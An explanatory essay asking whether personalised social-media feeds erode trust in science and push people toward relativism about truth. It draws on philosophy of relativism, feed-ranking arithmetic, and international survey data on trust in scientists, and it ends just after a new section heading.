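# Trust in Science and Personalised Feeds: Whether Algorithms Turn People into Relativists about Truth

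## The claim that personalised feeds undermine belief in shared truth

A personalised feed is a stream of posts that software chooses and orders for one user by predicting what that user will respond to. Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all work this way. Since the early 2000s legal scholars, activists and philosophers have worried that such filtering leaves citizens without common facts. A stronger version of the worry is that feeds split the public into groups with separate facts, that these groups stop trusting scientists, and that their members come to think truth differs from one group to the next. Philosophers call that last view relativism, which is different from distrusting scientists or disagreeing with them.

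### Where the claim came from

The worry that personalisation undermines shared truth predates today's feeds. The legal scholar Sunstein (2001) argued in *Republic.com* that democracy depends on shared experiences and on citizens meeting ideas they would not have chosen in advance. He borrowed the phrase "Daily Me" from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT to describe a package of news that each reader designs alone. His essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) gave examples that now look dated, including Zatso, a website where users built a personal newscast, and TiVo, a television recorder that learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes. In newspapers and on the evening news, by contrast, people might come across a story about Germany, or about crime in Los Angeles, without looking for it. Sunstein granted that people had always picked their own papers and magazines, and he called the change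 one of degree.

Sunstein also used group polarisation to explain what happens next. People who talk an issue over with like-minded others end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Psychologists have offered two explanations, and Sunstein thought there was massive evidence for both. A group that leans one way will produce more arguments for that side than against it, so its members hear a lopsided case. People also want the group to think well of them, so they shift towards whatever position seems dominant.

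Schudson replied in *Shaking Hands* that common experience comes from everyday life as well as the media, and that everyday life was probably not becoming less shared. He thought the concern reasonable but exaggerated.

Ten years later Eli Pariser, a political activist, blamed the software rather than the reader. He had coined the term "filter bubble" in 2010 for the narrowed supply of information that results from personalisation. In a New York Times essay of May 2011, excerpted in *The Filter Bubble* on the American history website Who Built America?, he wrote that two people who search Google for "Egypt" may get significantly different results because of what each has clicked on before, and that they will hardly notice. In his book of the same year, quoted in Nieman Reports' *Links that Bind Us*, he warned that instead of shared facts we were getting "parallel but separate universes".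 The magazine Reason objected that every culture filters what its members see, and that critics had been making this complaint about the web since 1995.

In Sunstein's account, readers themselves narrow what they read, which they could also do at a newsstand. Pariser attributes the narrowing to algorithms, so testing his claim requires separating the effect of the ranking from what users would have chosen anyway.

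The word "post-truth" entered public debate in 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. Oxford Dictionaries' *Word of the Year 2016* (2016) defined it as describing circumstances in which objective facts shape public opinion less than emotion and personal belief do. The playwright Steve Tesich seems to have been the first to use the word in this sense, in 1992, long before personalised feeds existed. But DW's *'Post-truth' is Oxford Dictionaries' word of 2016* (2016) reported that Casper Grathwohl, the president of Oxford Dictionaries, linked the word's rise to social media as a source of news and to growing distrust of facts from the establishment. In *Post-Truth*, the philosopher McIntyre (2018) included the public's retreat into "information silos" among the causes of post-truth.

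*Rightfully-Placed Blame* (Wong, 2024), an article in a student research journal, combines most of the parts of the argument that already existed. It argues that recommendation software traps people in filter bubbles, misinformation spreads through the bubbles, trust falls, and post-truth politics follows. The trust it discusses is trust in government, so applying the argument to science also requires an account of why science needs the public's trust.

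### Why people depend on scientists' word

Few people can check a scientific finding for themselves. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, the first of which was that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine what he would have to do to get the evidence for any one of them, but not doing it for all of them, since "intellect is too small and life too short".

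Hardwig's analysis uses two people and a claim, *p*. Person A has done the research and has evidence for *p*. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig held that B's belief in *p* is then rational. B's reasons are evidence that A has carried out the inquiry that *p* calls for. They are not evidence for *p* itself, since the case for *p* grows no stronger when B finds out about A. Hardwig thought it absurd to call such beliefs irrational, because then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. He concluded that a layperson who reads up on a question and then overrules the experts will usually end up with worse beliefs than one who defers.

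Scientists also rely on what others tell them. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics experiment at Stanford whose paper had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched 300,000 interesting events to find 47 of the kind it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced and took it from colleagues.

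Hardwig allowed that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer when there is reason to think that an expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure. When the best experts disagree, the layperson has no good method for choosing between them, and must either suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis. A feed full of posts about corrupt scientists gives viewers the kind of reason Hardwig accepted, whether or not the posts are true. A feed that gives equal prominence to a handful of dissenting doctors can make experts look divided on a settled question. Both kinds of feed affect viewers' opinions of experts, so viewers don't need to look at any studies to be influenced.

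### How a feed is built

The large platforms describe roughly the same procedure. According to Meta, Facebook's system first gathers the posts a user could see from friends, groups and pages. More than 100 models then predict how the user will respond to each post, using thousands of signals such as what the user has liked before and how long they look at photos. The system combines these predictions into a "relevance score" for each post, ranks the posts by score, and then adds recommended posts and advertisements.

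X has published more of the detail. Its feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers, as X (2026) explains, and the formula at the centre is short:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted chance that this user takes it)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post. Scoring narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50, and 35 reach the screen.

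A toy version has two actions, a like with a weight of 1 and a comment with a weight of 5, and two posts, one attacking vaccines and one from a health agency. Ann and Ben both use the platform.

| User | Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Attack on vaccines | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.06 × 5 = 0.40 |
| Ann | Health agency | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.25 |
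| Ben | Attack on vaccines | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.07 |
| Ben | Health agency | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.30 |

Ann's feed puts the attack first and Ben's puts the health agency first only because the predictions for them differ. The formula and the weights are the same for both, and nothing in the arithmetic refers to vaccines or to truth.

Ann is also twice as likely to like the agency's post as the attack. The attack comes first because she is more likely to comment on it, even though her comment might be a furious rebuttal. If the weight of a comment were *w* instead of 5, the attack would come first for Ann only when 0.10 + 0.06*w* is greater than 0.20 + 0.01*w*, or when *w* is above 2. For Ben, the agency's post comes first whatever the weight, so a company can change the top post for Ann but not for Ben by changing this one number. Ordering posts by the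 predicted chance that a user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching is called engagement ranking.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news article on X's August code, listed the actual weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link to send to someone. A report to the moderators had a weight of −234. Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to the code to correct this. Each weight is multiplied by the chance that the particular viewer will take that action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. With a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.0001 chance of a report, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

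Some parts of these systems work against narrow feeds. Facebook asks users in surveys whether posts were worth their time and uses the answers in its predictions. X ranks an author's second and third posts lower and spreads similar posts apart. This variety may not extend to opinions, since five authors can attack vaccines in five different ways.

The weights also change. In 2023 a reply on Twitter counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By August 2026 a reply counted for as much as five retweets. By December the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, according to one user's reading of the code (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). A study of one platform's feed in one year may therefore be a poor guide to what that feed does the next year.

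### The argument in four steps

The claim about science and truth is easier to test in pieces:

1. Feeds show people different things.
2. The difference is large enough to change beliefs and to remove shared epistemic ground, meaning the facts, trusted sources and standards of evidence that people on different sides of a dispute have in common.
3. People then stop trusting scientists as common authorities.
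4. They conclude that truth, or what counts as a good reason, differs from group to group.

The example of Ann and Ben illustrates only step 1. Whether their shared ground disappears depends on details the example leaves out: how many such posts they see, whether Ann scrolls down to the agency's post, and how much of what she knows about vaccines comes from her doctor or her sister.

Seeing different information does not automatically make people lose trust either. In *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, Nguyen (2020) distinguishes settings where other voices are merely missing from settings where members have learned to distrust them. Step 3 requires that distrust. Ann might also lose trust in vaccine researchers but still believe astronomers.

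Step 4 is the hardest to justify. Someone who thinks scientists are lying about vaccines still thinks there is a truth about vaccines. The philosopher Hannon makes this objection to the whole post-truth story in *The Politics of Post-Truth*, pointing out that even people who believe the earth is flat think it is *true* that the earth is flat. He argues that most voters find their own political views obviously correct and cannot see why others disagree, which is close to the opposite of relativism. His argument is mostly conceptual, though, and finding out how many people hold relativist views requires data.

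The argument needs every step to be true, so it can be much less likely to hold than any single step. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of being true given the steps before it, the whole argument has about a 24% chance of holding. A step can also be true for reasons unrelated to feeds. Trust in scientists may fall because of a scandal or party politics, so a fall in trust does not by itself support the argument.

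### What the different kinds of study can show

An audit records what a feed delivers. Researchers collect the posts shown to volunteers' accounts or to dummy accounts, then compare them across accounts or with a time-ordered feed. This is the right tool for step 1, but it does not measure how users interpreted the posts.

A survey might show that people who get their news from social media trust scientists less, but this correlation has several possible explanations. The feeds may have lowered their trust, people who already distrusted scientists may have looked for other sources, or something else, such as age or political allegiance, may explain both. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show which came first, but it does not rule out an outside cause.

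The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a randomised experiment from 2026. Five hundred Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first rated 72 short posts on six topics. A new group of 1,000 then stated their beliefs on those topics, saw feeds of three posts each, and stated their beliefs again. Each person was randomly assigned one of five rules for ranking the posts. Ranking by what a person's own political side had approved produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so later differences between them are due to the feeds or to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ranking can change beliefs. It is weaker evidence about Facebook or X, because the feeds were three posts long, the personalisation was by political side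 rather than by individual, and the experimenters measured beliefs straight afterwards.

Studies mainly report the size of such effects in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting value, and headlines often confuse the two. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If the share of people who trust scientists drops from 80% to 76%, it has dropped by 4 percentage points, or by 5% of its starting value.

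For answers on a scale, researchers express effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If people rate their trust from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.08 points on the scale. That would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, while an effect of 0.5 would move the same person to about the 69th. An experiment needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest effect may exist even when a small study detects none.

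## What epistemic relativism is and what it is confused with

In the last step of the argument about feeds, people conclude that truth, or what counts as a good reason, differs from group to group. These are two views. Truth relativism is the view that truth itself depends on a person or a culture, so that "this vaccine is safe" could be true for Ann and false for Ben. Philosophers call the personal version subjectivism and the group version cultural relativism. Epistemic relativism is the view that beliefs are justified only relative to a set of epistemic standards, and that no set is more correct than the rest. An epistemic standard is a rule for what counts as a good reason to believe something, such as "trust a large trial over a friend's story".

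A person can be an epistemic relativist without being a relativist about truth. Suppose Ann thinks that the vaccine either causes seizures or doesn't, and that the answer is the same for everybody. She is still an epistemic relativist if she also thinks that nothing makes trials a better guide to the answer than friends' stories.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on relativism, the philosopher Martin Kusch separates descriptive from normative relativism. Descriptive relativists observe that different cultures have fundamentally different standards, which leaves open whether one culture has the right ones. Normative relativists deny that any standards are absolutely right. Disagreement alone doesn't establish either view. For example, a poll in which Republicans and Democrats believe different things about the climate doesn't show even that descriptive relativism is true,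 because the two groups may have the same standards but have heard different evidence.

### Boghossian's three theses

The philosopher Paul Boghossian gave a much-debated definition of epistemic relativism in his book *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), and Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, restated it in reply to critics. He calls a set of epistemic standards an epistemic system. The relativist then holds three theses:

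1. **Non-absolutism.** There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of information justifies.
2. **Relationism.** If someone's claim that "this evidence justifies that belief" is to have any chance of being true, it has to mean "according to the epistemic system I accept, this evidence justifies that belief".
3. **Pluralism.** There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make one of them more correct than any other.

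Boghossian modelled relationism on physics. "The ship is moving" is incomplete until the speaker adds a frame of reference, since a ship moving relative to the shore is at rest relative to its cargo. Similarly, the relativist thinks that "the trial justifies the belief" is incomplete until the speaker adds a system.

Relativism needs pluralism as well as relationism. If justification depended on a system but one system were uniquely correct, people could simply use that one. A shorter essay by Boghossian, in *Epistemic Relativism*, uses the example of table manners. Slurping noodles is rude in the West, while in Japan it can be rude not to slurp. Both customs fall under a single rule for everyone, to do as the locals do at the table, so the difference between them isn't relativism. By the same reasoning, someone who wants stricter proof in a criminal court than in a newsroom isn't an epistemic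 relativist, as long as they think those standards are right for everyone.

According to Kusch, few relativists accept that all epistemic systems are equally valid, though critics often sum up relativism that way. The Edinburgh sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor, well-known defenders of relativism about science, denied in 1982 that all beliefs are equally true. They held that researchers should look for the local causes that make any belief credible, whether it is true or false. Many relativists make the more modest claim that nobody can rank epistemic systems, even as equals, without using one of them.

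### Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine

Philosophers usually test these ideas on a dispute from 1615, when Paolo Foscarini, a Neapolitan priest, published an essay arguing that Copernican astronomy, in which the earth moves around the sun, raised no problem for interpreting Scripture. He sent it to Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a learned Jesuit and an important officer of the Inquisition, who disagreed and sent a copy of his reply to Galileo. Galileo had by then seen moons circling Jupiter and the phases of Venus through his telescope. But as *Galileo and the Inquisition* explains, both he and the Inquisition knew that these observations were compatible with a motionless earth.

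The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought, as he wrote in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), that we have no way to call Bellarmine's appeal to Scripture illogical or unscientific. In a passage that First Things' *Inventing science* quotes, he wrote that the "grid" of ideas that would rule out such evidence emerged only in the later seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and "was not there to be appealed to" when Galileo stood trial. Rorty refused to call himself a relativist because he did not think all beliefs were equally good. He preferred "ethnocentrism", since in his view people can justify their beliefs only through agreement with their peers. Boghossian, among others, saw no difference between this position and relativism.

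In Boghossian's version of the case, Bellarmine's epistemic system included a standard called Revelation, under which what the Bible says about certain matters, including the heavens, justifies a belief unless something outweighs it. Galileo's system had no such standard. If Revelation was fundamental for Bellarmine, meaning that he did not derive it from any other standard, then Galileo could not fault him by Bellarmine's own standards. The relativist takes this as a real example of two systems, neither of which is more correct than the other.

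Boghossian replied that Revelation cannot have been fundamental for Bellarmine, who relied on his eyes to tell that the sun was shining or that the moon was half full. Switching to Scripture for other questions about the same sky, without a reason, would have been arbitrary, and Boghossian thinks we may reject an arbitrary system out of hand. It is more charitable to suppose that Bellarmine trusted the Bible because he believed there was evidence that God was its author. In that case, he and Galileo shared their basic standards and disagreed about the evidence for the Bible.

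In *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, Kusch replies that Boghossian has the history wrong and that Bellarmine had reasons for relying on Scripture about the heavens. The dominant physics of his day had different laws for the heavens and for the region below the moon, so different sources of knowledge might suit each. Nobody could observe the earth's motion with the data then available, or demonstrate it by Aristotle's standards, which required necessarily true premises. Bellarmine also wrote that "in a case of doubt" one may not depart from the Scriptures as the Church Fathers explained them.

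Kusch's history refutes the charge of arbitrariness, but I think it also weakens the example as a case for relativism.

The words "in a case of doubt" make the authority of Scripture depend on how strong the other evidence is. Bellarmine's letter also allowed that if someone truly demonstrated the earth's motion, theologians would have to reinterpret the passages that seemed to deny it. The philosopher Ernan McMullin describes a rule of this kind as the most conservative approach open to the Church, and notes that even it does not give theology absolute priority over the study of nature. Galileo and Bellarmine therefore both accepted observation, demonstration and the principle that Scripture gives way to proof. They disagreed about how much proof was needed and what to believe in the meantime. That is a difference in standards, but a much smaller one than the relativist's argument requires.

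### The argument from circularity

A better argument for relativism does not depend on any one historical case. Boghossian constructed it on the relativist's behalf before attacking it, and Kusch breaks it into six steps:

1. People meet epistemic systems that differ from their own in at least one fundamental standard.
2. Anyone who meets such a system and keeps their own owes a justification for keeping it.
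3. They can only draw on their own standards to give one, since they have no others.
4. A justification of a standard must not rely on that same standard.
5. So nobody can have a justified belief that their own system is better than a rival.
6. If there were absolute facts about which standards are correct, people could come to have justified beliefs about them. So there are no such facts.

Suppose someone asks Ben why he trusts controlled trials. He answers that treatments that passed trials have worked better than treatments healers recommended. When asked how he knows, he points to controlled comparisons. A person who consults an oracle can similarly reply that the oracle says oracles are reliable.

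Boghossian rejects the demand for justification in step 2 as too broad. He thinks people have to justify their own system only when a rival is impressive enough to make them legitimately doubt it. An oracle with no record of success does not meet that condition. He also thinks circular justification is ruled out only for standards that people already have some independent reason to doubt. Until such doubts arise, everyone has what he calls a blind entitlement to use their existing system without first proving it correct.

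Kusch, drawing on Bloor, answers that if Ben may defend his standards with a circular argument, so may the oracle's client, and both have the same blind entitlement. Boghossian may have shown that Ben is entitled to his standards, but he has not given Ben a neutral proof that they are superior. Kusch also doubts that a circular defence, which relies on standards Ben inherited from a particular history, could show that he is moving towards absolute ones.

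Both philosophers can be right about this, because the relativist's conclusion depends on the assumption in step 6 that people could come to know any facts there are about correct standards. Without it, the argument supports only scepticism about standards, which differs from relativism in allowing that one set of standards might be best even if nobody can tell which.

Boghossian also argues that nobody can coherently be an epistemic relativist. Someone who says "this evidence justifies believing in ghosts" is recommending a belief. Adding "according to the system I accept" turns the recommendation into a report of what the system contains, and a person who rejects the system could agree with that report. Relativists who may make only such reports cannot recommend any belief. Gideon Rosen suggested that accepting a system might mean following commands of the form "given this evidence, believe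 that!" and dropping any that turned out to produce unreliable beliefs. Boghossian replied that the commands that produce reliable beliefs would then be correct and the others incorrect, which contradicts pluralism.

Kusch responds that the complaint about mere reports would count against Boghossian too. Believers in absolute standards also have an epistemic system, and nobody expects them to begin every judgment with "according to the one correct system". People can say "the trial justifies the belief" and mean just that, whatever their philosophy. Kusch concludes that the only way to find out whether speakers are relativists is to ask about their philosophical views. If so, we can learn little about whether people are relativists from what they post about vaccines.

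### Whether truth relativism refutes itself

Truth relativism faces an older objection. The Greek thinker Protagoras, who lived in the fifth century BC, taught that "man is the measure of all things". The same wind can be cold for one person and hot for another, and he thought that each is right about how it is for them. Plato attacked the doctrine in his dialogue *Theaetetus*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* sets out his argument in four steps:

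1. Most people believe that Protagoras's doctrine is false.
2. Protagoras believes that it is true.
3. By his own doctrine, he must accept that his opponents' view is true.
4. So he must believe that his own doctrine is false.

The usual answer is that step 3 leaves out the words "for them". Protagoras has to accept only that his opponents' view is true for them, which doesn't contradict his belief that his own doctrine is true for him. But he can no longer tell his opponents that they are mistaken, which makes it hard to see why he would argue with them. One reply is that a belief is true for a person if that person would hold it after reasoning well, by their own standards, from all the relevant information. Protagoras could then argue with his opponents in the hope of persuading them by their own standards.

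The philosopher Harvey Siegel asks what "true for me" means. The simplest reading is "I believe it". "False for them" then means only that they don't believe it, which we can say without a theory of relative truth. Siegel doubts that relativists can give "true for me" a meaning that is stronger than belief but weaker than plain truth.

Another philosopher, Steven Hales, concedes that "everything is relative" is inconsistent. He replaces it with "everything that is true is relatively true", and argues that this is consistent in a logic he developed. Many relativists avoid the problem by limiting their claim to taste or morality, since a theory about taste is not itself a matter of taste. Epistemic relativism as Boghossian defines it also avoids Plato's argument, because it uses the ordinary notion of truth. But its defenders have to admit that their arguments justify it only relative to their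 own standards.

Even a decisive refutation would not show that few people believe the doctrine, since people can hold inconsistent views.

### Deep disagreement

Some disputes are hard to settle because people disagree about the standards for settling them. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) compares these with ordinary arguments. In one ordinary argument, a driver says he chose his route to pick up the fish last, and his companion answers that they should go to the grocery last, or the ice cream will melt. The exchange works because both want the fish fresh and the ice cream frozen. Likewise, two people who disagree about which baseball player hit more triples last year can look it up, because both trust the record book.

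Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between the underlying principles that arguments usually rely on. Two people may agree on when a fetus's heart starts beating and when it could survive outside the womb, and still disagree about abortion because they disagree about whether a fetus is a person. This can happen even if neither is biased or confused. Fogelin concluded that argument cannot resolve such disputes, though he did not think they were common.

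He took the idea from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notes. Wittgenstein thought that people can doubt some things only because they don't doubt others, and he compared the undoubted things to the hinges on which a door turns. He imagined people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. We could give them reasons to change, but the reasons would run out, and "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

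Other philosophers think Fogelin was too pessimistic. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argued that the two sides can rationally resolve a deep disagreement by both suspending judgment. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, used cases mainly from Wittgenstein to argue that reason sometimes helps to resolve such disagreements.

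"Deep disagreement" has more than one meaning. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two in Fogelin's essay. In the first, the dispute depends on a belief that no reason could support or undermine. In the second, each side could give reasons for everything it believes, but not reasons the other side accepts. Disputes about vaccines look more like the second, because both sides offer evidence and each rejects the other's sources.

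People can disagree deeply without being relativists. Wittgenstein wrote that when two principles really cannot be reconciled, "each man declares the other a fool and heretic", and people who say that about each other both think there is a right answer.

### Four people who could pass for relativists

Commentators on post-truth politics might say that any of these four people has given up on truth. Clara refuses a vaccine and cites studies that contradict the official ones. David believes the vaccine is harmful and says, "that is my truth". Elena thinks every source lies. Farid has taken the vaccine and thinks people who refuse it are wrong, but he respects their right to refuse and stays friends with them. Three questions distinguish their positions.

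| Person | Is there one truth about whether the vaccine is safe? | Can people find it out? | Is someone who believes the opposite mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Yes | Yes, from the right studies | Yes |
| David | No | Each person has their own | No |
| Elena | Yes | No | Perhaps, but nobody can tell |
| Farid | Yes | Yes, from the health agencies | Yes |

Clara and Farid give the same answers and differ only in which authorities they trust. Clara would not cite studies if she thought that truth varied from person to person, and by citing them she accepts that studies are good evidence. Her dispute with the health agency resembles a dispute about baseball in which one side thinks that somebody has falsified the record book. Fogelin noted that we can imagine a world where the record books are systematically distorted, but have no reason to think we live in it. Clara thinks she has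 a reason to believe this about medical journals. She distrusts particular institutions, and how people come to trust different sources is a separate question from whether they are relativists.

Clara may also be dogmatic, meaning that no evidence would change her mind. She is dogmatic if she would dismiss any study that found the vaccine safe, simply because of what it found. Serafini (2023), in *The old-new epistemology of digital journalism*, argues that dogmatism describes online groups better than relativism does. Many media scholars have linked online news to a relativist culture in which every interpretation is legitimate, but in Serafini's view each group treats its own account as the absolute truth and wants it to prevail. The argument fits Clara, though it is conceptual and presents no new data.

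David is the only clear relativist of the four, and only if he means "my truth" literally. The phrase can also mean "my experience" or "what I believe", which is Siegel's point about "true for me". One way to tell is to ask him whether a person who calls the vaccine safe is wrong. If he says yes, he was only stating his opinion emphatically. If he says no, because it is safe for them and harmful for him, he is a truth relativist of the subjectivist kind, unless he has an allergy that really does make the vaccine harmful for him, which everyone can agree about.

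Elena is a sceptic, someone who thinks we cannot know what is true. Scepticism and relativism can start from the same premise. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued, much as Protagoras did, that things appear differently to different observers, but he concluded that we should suspend judgment about what they are really like.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt's essay *Truth and Politics* (1967) describes how a person might come to think as Elena does. Arendt argued that when lies consistently replace facts, people lose the sense by which they find their bearings in the real world, including the distinction between truth and falsehood, rather than coming to believe the lies. The state she feared goes further than scepticism, because people in it may stop asking what is true at all. They still differ from David, who thinks he has a truth of his own, but they and David might tick the same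 box on a questionnaire, which is a problem for surveys that try to measure relativism.

Farid is tolerant. People often defend relativism as the tolerant view, and Kusch treats it as an open question whether tolerance requires relativism. The case that it doesn't is fairly strong. Tolerating a view usually means putting up with something one thinks is wrong. Farid does this, but David has no need to. Critics of relativism add that if all values are relative, tolerance has value only for people who already value it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that knowing one's convictions are partly an accident of history may encourage tolerance just as well as relativism.

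Farid can even think that some people who disagree with him are being reasonable. Boghossian describes Marco and Paolo, who have the same evidence for a claim. Marco is a little less cautious and believes it, while Paolo wants stronger evidence and suspends judgment. Small differences in caution seem rationally acceptable, so neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Jurors who have heard the same testimony can split in the same way, although the defendant either committed the crime or did not.

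## Whether trust in scientists is falling

If personalised feeds reduce trust in scientists, surveys should show that trust falling, especially where people rely on feeds most. Most surveys do show a fall since 2020, though a smaller one than some headlines suggest.

### What surveys measure

Polls since 2025 have produced four very different figures for trust in science or scientists in Britain. *Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026), a report by the think tank More in Common and the research charity Wellcome, found that 84% of people had at least some trust in science and 34% trusted it "a lot". An analysis of another survey, in Dementia Researcher's *Wellcome Global Monitor 2026* (2026), put "a lot" at 51%. YouGov asked people to rate their trust in scientists out of ten, and 63% gave seven or more (Research Agenda, *Data*, 2026). Comparing two years therefore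 requires checking that the pollsters asked the same question in the same way.

Answers also depend on whom or what the question is about. "Science" may mean a method, a body of knowledge or everyday technology, whereas scientists are people with employers. In the YouGov survey, 54% had high trust in climate scientists, 42% in scientists working for the government and 34% in those working for private companies. In another British survey, 87% trusted university scientists to follow rules and regulations, about the same as in 2019, according to The Oxford Scientist's *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025*. Trust in scientists elsewhere in the public and private sectors fell.

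Trust also combines several judgements. In a study published in 2025, Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues asked 71,922 people in 68 countries about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill towards the public and openness to other views. The average trust score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. But 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most of them were honest, 56% thought they cared about people's wellbeing, and only 42% thought they paid attention to what others think. Posts about corrupt scientists could therefore lower the ratings for honesty and goodwill without changing the rating for competence.

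A high score isn't necessarily good news, because opinion surveys measure only how much people trust a source, not whether that trust is warranted. Trust is warranted when the source is competent and honest, and when people trust it for reasons that track those qualities. Suppose 80% of a town trust the laboratory that tests its water, and the laboratory starts inventing its results. The next survey may still show 80%, because the residents haven't found out. If they do find out and the figure drops to 20%, they are better informed than before. For this reason RAND Europe's *Public Trust in Science and Scientific Trustworthiness* (2026), a set of reports that Wellcome commissioned, covers both how much the public trusts science and what makes scientific practice trustworthy.

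### The worldwide trend

The Wellcome Global Monitor is the largest survey of attitudes to science. For the latest edition (Wellcome, 2026), the polling company Gallup interviewed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries in 2025. Gallup asked whether they trust science a lot, some, not much or not at all, as it had in 2018 and 2020. The table covers the 108 countries that took part all three times.

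| | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust science a lot or some | 77% | 80% | 72% |
| Trust science little or not at all | 13% | 13% | 19% |
| Gave neither answer | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Trust scientists a lot | 34% | 43% | 32% |

When trust in scientists rose at the start of the pandemic in 2020, the gain came, on balance, from people who had previously given no opinion, and the share with little or no trust did not shrink. Since then, trust has fallen below its 2018 level, and the share with little or no trust has grown from 13% to 19%. Even so, Mark Henderson of Wellcome said there "isn't a crisis or a wholesale collapse", according to Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026). People still trust scientists far more than national governments, which 26% trust a lot, or journalists, whom 17% trust a lot.

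The peak in 2020 may be partly an artefact of how the survey was done. Because of the pandemic, Gallup interviewed people by telephone that year, even in countries where it normally sends interviewers to their homes. Telephone surveys miss people without phones, who are often poorer, and poorer people trust science less. Comparing 2018 with 2025 is therefore safer than comparing either year with 2020.

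Trust in science varies far more between countries than from year to year. In 2025 the share of people trusting science a lot ranged from 67.9% in Spain to 5.8% in Togo, according to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026). Strong trust fell in all 14 regions of the world after 2020, but Dementia Researcher reports that only five have less trust than in 2018: Australia and New Zealand, sub-Saharan Africa, and western, central and eastern Asia. Northern America, Northern Europe and five other regions are roughly back to their 2018 levels, and Western and Southern Europe are above theirs.

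The study of 68 countries gives a different picture of Africa, with Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya among the four countries with the most trust, according to ScienceBlog's *Global trust in science soars post pandemic*. Cologna and colleagues recruited mostly online, which in poorer countries favours educated people in cities, so their respondents were probably more trusting than other people in those countries. The word "soars" in the headline is wrong, because the researchers measured trust only once and so can't show a rise or a fall.

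### The United States

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 86% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in January 2019 and 87% did in April 2020. The figure fell to 77% by December 2021 and reached a low of 73% in 2023. In October 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,111 adults, it was 77% again.

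Nearly all of this fall happened among Republicans. Their figure dropped from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021 and has stayed between 61% and 66% since. The figure for Democrats has stayed between 86% and 91% throughout. The gap between the parties has grown from about 6 points to 25.

Pew's figures also show that White Americans had more confidence in scientists than Black Americans did before the pandemic, and that the two groups now have about the same. The gap closed mainly because White Republicans lost confidence.

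The General Social Survey, which researchers at the University of Chicago have run since the 1970s, also shows a decline. It asks how much confidence people have in those running the scientific community, and the share answering "a great deal" was 48% in both 2018 and 2021 and 39% in 2022. By 2021 the survey had moved from home interviews to mostly online answers, which makes comparisons with earlier decades risky. But the figure stayed the same through that change, so the later drop is probably real. The 2021 survey had ended by May, before much of the Republican decline that Pew recorded.

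Wellcome's survey seems to contradict this. In 2025, 52% of Americans told Gallup that they trust science a lot, twice the worldwide share of 26%. *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* (Salisbury, 2026) quotes Wellcome's description of the United States as "a striking break from the global trend". Also in 2025, only 28% of Americans told Pew that they had a great deal of confidence in scientists.

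Much of the conflict is only apparent, because trust in a country can start high, fall and still be above average. Wellcome also asked about science, while Pew asked about scientists' motives, and a person who admires vaccines and space telescopes may still suspect that researchers serve their own interests. In addition, members of Pew's panel mostly answer online, while Gallup has long interviewed Americans by telephone.

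In Wellcome's survey, trust in scientists in Northern America is close to its 2018 level, while Pew's figure is 9 points lower than in January 2019. Pew is the better guide to the American trend because its sample is about five times as large as Gallup's usual thousand per country and its series has eight readings rather than three. Wellcome's survey is more useful for comparing Americans with people in other nations.

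### Britain's reported fall from 63% to 34%

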